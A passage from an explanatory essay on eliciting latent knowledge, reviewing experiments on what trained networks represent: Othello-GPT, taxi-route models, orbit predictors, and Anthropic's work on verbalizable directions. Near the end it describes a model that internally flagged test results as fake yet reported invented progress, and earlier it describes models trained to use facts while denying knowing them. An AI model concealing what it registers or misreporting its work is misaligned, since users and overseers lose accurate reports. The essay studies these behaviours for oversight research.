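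Christiano and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by considering only unambiguous questions that already make sense to people. In one of their borderline examples, an AI explains flu by viruses, while its overseers believe in miasma, or bad air. Ten people fall ill after a party, and someone asks the AI whether there was miasma. Christiano and colleagues think it should probably say yes, because something real at the party produced the pattern that people call miasma. If a terrorist had poisoned the guests, it should say no. But they would not count a wrong answer in either case as a convincing failure, because the human concept is too vague.

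They also imagine tiny machines in the brain of a man called Bob. When asked for a random number between 1 and 10, Bob says 7 because the machines have influenced him. "Randomness" is an acceptable explanation, since people have no better account of why anyone picks 7. When asked for the capital of France, Bob says Paris because a machine has computed the answer and moved his neurons. The explanation that he learned the answer in school would be plainly wrong.

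The restriction deals with knowledge that is unreportable because people lack the concepts to ask about it. It does not address how much computation the translator needs to answer a question. "Is the diamond in the room?" is equally clear whether the translator has to examine one node or 10¹³.

It also affects who has to prove what. Someone can show that a training method fails by choosing a case in which the predictor obviously knows the answer, but to show that eliciting knowledge is impossible, they have to find a case in which the predictor knows the answer and no practical reporter can exist. In the exchange with Demski, the ELK report's side observed that such arguments very often involve murky cases, where it is unclear that the model knows anything. Evidence from staged tampering could make some of those cases less murky, but it could not settle the matter for a plan that nobody can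 check. We would have to assume that the predictor treats that plan as it treated the staged ones, and a search for plans with perfect forecasts may select exactly the plans for which that assumption is false.

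## What experiments on trained predictors show

Researchers who train a network on a board game or a street map know every hidden fact in that small world, so they can compare what the network has learned with the truth. Most networks studied this way are pure predictors. Work on large language models needs more care because, after most leading models learn to predict text, companies train them further to carry out tasks and please users.

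### A board that the network never sees

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each move was one of 60 symbols, because the four central squares start full. The network received no rules and no picture of a board, and nothing in the input showed which squares were neighbours.

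After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy with no games that began with one opening move. On games that did begin with that move, this copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

The hidden fact is what each square contains. The list of moves determines it, much as the action sequence determines the tampering, but the network has to work it out. Linear probes misread the squares more than 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer got the error down to 1.7% on the trained network, compared with about 26% on an untrained one.

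Li and colleagues then edited the network's representation of the board. They chose a square, adjusted the activations until the probe classified that square differently, for example as black instead of white, and let the network finish its computation. Changing a single disc alters which moves are legal, so they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Without the edit, it averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board.

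The figure of 2.68 is in effect a swap-test result, since it scores predictions made for one position against a different position. The edit tests the causal criterion, because it changes only the internal board and the predictions change to match. The single-case criterion also looks satisfied, since the unedited predictions fit the real board much better than the altered one. Othello-GPT is a pure predictor trained on random moves with no reward for winning, and on the accuracy view it knows the position. The edits worked even on 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, with an average of 0.06 errors per position, so the network was not just looking up positions from its training data.

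The linear probes failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time, against 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so working out its colour requires combining whose disc it is with whose turn it is. This is like computing the parity of two bits, which a linear probe cannot do. Using the "mine" and "yours" categories, Nanda and colleagues could also edit the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position compared with 2.72 without the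 edit.

The Othello experiments also give some evidence about the flawless theft, in which the predictor did not need to keep its location variable correct. Most squares on an Othello board have no effect on whether a particular move is legal. When Li and colleagues changed the network's representation of one square at a time, its prediction of a move depended mainly on the squares that made that move legal. But the probes could also read the rest of the board, so the network was keeping track of squares it did not need for that prediction.

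Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often settled on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finished computing the board state. It may have a shortcut, since late in the game almost any empty square is a legal move. But editing the internal board still redirected its predictions in these endgames, with 0.112 errors per position, so the network was still using that board. The parallel with the theft is only partial, because a square that makes no difference now may decide which moves are legal five turns later, whereas a stolen diamond may never affect another frame.

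*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the test to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, which the researchers trained to predict Othello moves. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without using labelled boards, and found that different models had learned similar features. This similarity makes it less likely that an investigator contrived the translation from features to board. The match satisfies the tracking view but does not test the causal criterion. One of the seven, Flan-T5, did not begin as a pure predictor, because Google had already tuned it to follow instructions.

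### Beliefs about a hidden process

The list of moves determines an Othello position. A system that predicts a camera's output usually faces uncertainty, and the best it can do is hold the right probabilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether networks trained only to predict the next symbol do this.

They generated the symbols with hidden Markov models, processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. One of their simplest examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who starts partway through doesn't know which of the three steps comes next and so begins with a probability of one third for each. When a symbol *x* appears, the observer updates by Bayes' rule:

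new belief = (old belief × *T*ₓ) / P(*x*)

where *T*ₓ is a table of the probabilities that the process emits *x* while moving from each state to each other state.

After a 0 and then a 1, the observer can be certain the random bit is next. After a 1 and then a 0, two explanations are equally likely. Either the 0 was the random bit and a fixed 0 follows, or the 1 was the random bit and a fixed 1 follows. In both situations the next symbol is 0 with probability 50%, and even the best forecast has an expected loss of 1 bit. If the next symbol is 0, the symbol after it must be 0 if the history was 0 then 1, and 1 if the history was 1 then 0.

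An observer who confused the two histories would therefore predict the next symbol just as well, but could then be completely confident in a wrong prediction. A swap test that scored only the next symbol would show no knowledge of the difference between the histories. On the accuracy view, whether a predictor knows the difference depends on how far ahead we add up the loss, as it did in the example of the screen that might rip after the theft.

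Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on two more complicated processes. One of them has three hidden states and three symbols. We can plot an observer's belief about the current hidden state as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state. An ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal in this triangle. They fitted a linear map from the 64 activations at the last layer to these beliefs, and the mapped activations formed the same fractal. The map still worked when they fitted it to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern collapsed.

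The other process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An ideal observer of this process can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. A linear map could recover these beliefs from all the network's layers together, but not from any single layer. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), and matched distances between next-symbol forecasts much less closely (R² = 0.31). This is a fairly mild case of diffuse knowledge, because a map this simple can extract the knowledge when given every layer.

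These networks are pure predictors and meet the relevance criterion, since the best forecasts depend on the hidden state. Their activations also correlate with the right beliefs. But Shai and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether the forecasts changed, so the causal criterion remains untested. Good prediction also does not require representing the beliefs linearly, since someone has built a transformer by hand that predicts the second process perfectly without doing so. The processes have only three to five hidden states, whereas a board game or a language has so many that a network would have to compress its beliefs. Shai and colleagues leave open what the compression would keep.

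### Good directions from a bad map

A predictor can also have low loss and a poor model of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board, yet on a grid 1,000 rows high its predictions are legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

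Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model allows exactly the legal next steps after every history, it also allows exactly the legal sequences. Getting the next step nearly right carries no such assurance, as the Connect-4 program shows. They therefore look further ahead, with two tests. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same situation, after which the model should allow the same continuations. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different situations and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after one history and illegal after the other. Two scores summarise how well the model separates them:

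recall = real differences that the model also makes / all real differences

precision = differences the model makes that are real / all differences the model makes

The Connect-4 program treats every position alike, so its recall is 0.

For a realistic case, Vafa and colleagues used the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated routes between these points and trained transformers to predict each next direction, such as "east". Nearly 100% of the predicted directions were possible, the models usually found the shortest route, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's location. But the models did badly on the new tests. The street map reconstructed from a model's predictions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers crossing other streets. The models' route-finding broke down when a detour forced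 the taxi off its course.

A network fails the compression test if it allows different continuations for two taxis at the same corner with the same destination. Something other than location and destination is then affecting its forecast, though a probe might still find a "location" feature that is right nearly all the time. Vafa and colleagues treated the models as black boxes and edited no features, so their work does not test the causal criterion. It does show that inferring knowledge of a map from good directions is risky. On the accuracy view, these pure predictors know which turns are possible on ordinary trips, but they fail the single-case criterion on detours.

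They report similar results for Othello. These results are compatible with the success of the editing experiments if an internal board determines most of a network's predictions and traces of move order affect the rest.

These tests may require more than training rewarded. In one of the three sets of training data, every taxi took the shortest path. A predictor of such taxis should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination. But Vafa and colleagues count the map as recovered only if the model gives every legal turn a positive probability, so even a perfect predictor of these taxis would fail.

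Despite this complaint, a failure of compression still counts against a model. If two taxis on shortest paths to the same address meet at a corner, they should go the same way from there, unless two routes are equally short. Another data set consists of random walks, which do not favour turns towards a destination, yet Vafa and colleagues report that every model's implied map bore little resemblance to Manhattan.

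In a more technical reply, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) changes the test so that no trip requires planning further ahead than the training trips did, because bad planning can lead a model to make unplanned turns that look like errors in its map. It also uses 48 layers instead of the original 12, since keeping track of a position through many turns takes many steps of computation. The extra depth improved performance substantially, while wider layers made almost no difference. Part of the original failure may therefore come from networks that were too shallow to keep track of the taxi's position.

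*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) returns to the Manhattan routes with 12-layer networks trained to predict several future steps at once. The process that emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit gives a reason to try this, because some histories that lead to the same forecast for the next symbol lead to different forecasts for the next two. Shai and colleagues argue that ideal prediction would require the same beliefs under either objective, but that networks in practice fall short of the ideal and their beliefs may differ between the two. A network trained to predict several steps would still be a pure predictor, so any improvement would come from a better loss and not from giving the network a goal in the world.

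### Orbits without forces and sums without an algorithm

Vafa is also the first author of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which tests whether a network that forecasts planetary orbits has learned Newton's law of gravity:

*F* = *G* *m*₁ *m*₂ / *r*²

Here *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The method gives the trained network a small amount of data on a new task, such as predicting the force on a planet, and tests how it extrapolates. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should be enough to lead it to the right forces. It forecast orbits accurately, but the examples did not lead it to those forces, and the formula that best described its force predictions was nonsensical. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) adds that even 20 billion tokens of training data did not help,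 and that the reason for the failure remains unclear.

Here the network meets the accuracy view's relevance criterion, because if gravity had weakened with the cube of the distance, the planets would have moved differently and its forecasts would have been much worse. A swap to a world with inverse-cube gravity would therefore give it a high score. But the network fails the causal criterion if nothing in its computation corresponds to the force. The swap test shows that the forecasts depend on how gravity works, but they could do so without the network having learned the law, because the shape of an orbit already reflects it.

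Kepler was in a similar position in 1609, when he published his discovery that planets move in ellipses, 78 years before Newton explained the ellipses by a force. An astronomer using Kepler's laws could forecast a planet's position well without knowing about gravity, and most of us would say that this astronomer knew where the planet would be. We can say the same of the network, because it is a pure predictor of trajectories, trained to predict positions and not forces. The missing law matters when the task changes. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports that models with a stronger tendency towards the right world model also do better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depend on it. Answering the owner's questions would be such a task for the predictor in the vault.

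A network may also get the right answer without following any single method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", and sorts individual neurons by the rule each seems to follow. One neuron in layer 30, for example, raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005", and fits a rule for results between 4 and 6. Such rules could combine to solve 37 + 58 if one neuron raised the scores of answers from 90 to 99 and another raised the scores of answers ending in 5, since only 95 fits both rules.

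The models learned most of their arithmetic by predicting text, so the finding is relevant to pure predictors even if a company has trained a model further. If the rules overlap, removing one may hardly change the answers, as in the voting example. The accuracy view can accommodate this, because the forecast still depends on the numbers in the question. A reporter can also give the sum, since the sum is the forecast. But someone who asks whether the network carried the one is asking about a step that may never have happened. One could object that enough overlapping rules amount to an algorithm, though an unfamiliar one. A test would be whether the rules still give the right answers for numbers unlike those in the training data.

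### Getting a model to report

All of these experiments rely on an investigator to read the network. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) was an early test of whether an investigator can recover a truth that the model's output leaves out. It used EleutherAI's "quirky" models, which answer unreliably when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the earlier paper showed that linear probes could recover correct answers from the activations even when the models' outputs were wrong.

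A wrong answer for Bob is an accurate forecast of what Bob would say, just as a picture of a diamond can be an accurate forecast after a theft. The models' activations still contained the right answer when their output did not. This counts against the worry that a predictor will never work out more than its output shows. It is weaker evidence about a flawless theft, because the right answer may have been a useful step toward the wrong one, and a probe cannot show whether it was. The models were also not quite pure predictors, because the researchers had tuned them on questions and answers to produce the errors.

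More recent experiments use models trained to withhold information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by prompting the model and by reading its activations. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), they trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, gave replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective method of uncovering the fact in every setting was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue.

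None of these models is a pure predictor, and a predictor that had never learned to conceal anything would present a different problem. But the best method treats the model as a predictor again, by giving it text to continue. That method can't be used on the predictor in the vault, because its forecasts are video frames and it has never learned to put a fact into words.

*MechELK* (2026) builds something like the causal criterion into its method. It locates features that seem to carry knowledge, uses causal tests to separate them from accidental correlations, and then steers the model's activations to elicit that knowledge. It reports success in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. This figure depends on how one decides which facts the models actually knew.

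### What a language model can put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published evidence that a language model can report only a small part of what it computes. The research paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the experiments, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces them to general readers. Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is not a pure predictor because Anthropic trained it further as an assistant.

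The researchers estimated how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words that the model might produce, either immediately or later. Averaging this effect over a thousand texts gave a matrix *J* for each layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score of every word is then

word scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

where *h* is the list of activations and *W* is the table that the model normally uses to turn its last layer into words. A high score means that the activations would tend to make the model use that word in many contexts, even if it is not about to do so in this one. Each word has its own direction among the activations. About 25 of these directions are typically active at a time, and together they account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

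The model uses these directions in reasoning as well as in producing words. When the task was to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" scored highly partway through the computation, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

The researchers split the representation of each concept in two to test whether reports depend especially on this small part of the activations. The part along the word directions made up 6–7% of the representation's variation. They asked the model to think of an item and name it, and before it answered, they swapped one part of the item's representation for that of a different item. Swapping the small part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the much larger remainder.

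They then gave the model several tasks that required the same information. In one experiment, the text was in Spanish, and they swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". In another, the text had lines of a regular length, and they replaced the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties.

| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
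| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |
| Give the length of a line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text with lines of the same length | Breaks lines at about the right place | Breaks lines at the same place |

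The results were similar across eight passages in the language experiment and eleven in the line-length experiment. In the latter, numbers appeared among the high-scoring words when the task was to state the line length, but not when the model only had to continue the text, even though it broke the lines correctly. Information can therefore guide a prediction without being in a form the model can output as an answer, and a question can cause the model to convert it into that form.

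This is more encouraging than the hardest cases of diffuse knowledge, in which no practical translator exists. But the swaps also show that a report can rely on a different internal state from the one behind the forecast. After the language swap, the model's report gave the passage's language as French, but its continuation was still in Spanish. By the causal criterion, the model did not use the "Spanish" direction when it continued the text, so some other state must have carried the language. Someone who trusted the report would have been wrong about what the model's prediction relied on.

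In a wider test, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each position while the model predicted ordinary text. Most of its predictions changed little. Many of those that did change depended on something the model had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. This suggests that much of the computation that lowers the loss on ordinary text bypasses the part of the network that supports reports.

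The same kind of structure is present in the base model, which Anthropic had trained only to predict text, but further training changes its contents. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and said that the pain was gone, the high-scoring words in the assistant included "unsafe" and "dangerous", while those in the base model were "pain", "now" and "feels". The base model could still produce a suitable reply, but it tended to form the relevant concepts only when writing it. A pure predictor may therefore have less ready to report than experiments on assistants suggest.

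One observation comes close to sensor tampering. Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and a testing program returned invented results. While the model was reading them, the high-scoring words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", but its reply did not mention the results and reported invented progress instead. This suggests that a model can register false input without disclosing it. The researchers did not test whether removing the directions for these words would have changed the reply. The results could also be recognized as fake from their text, unlike a flawless forgery.

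The method can name only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. The researchers cannot make sense of some of its readings or predict which tasks will use the word directions. They warn that a harmful behavior might become automatic enough to bypass these directions, and they do not consider the method sufficient for monitoring a model.

This evidence also leaves open whether the model reports as a direct translator or as a human simulator. A person can see that a passage is in Spanish and can count the characters in a line, so on these questions the truth and a human's belief are the same. The swap from "Spanish" to "French" would change the report whether that direction represented the passage's actual language or the language a reader would think it was. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would need a passage that misleads readers but for which the model's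 predictions follow the truth.
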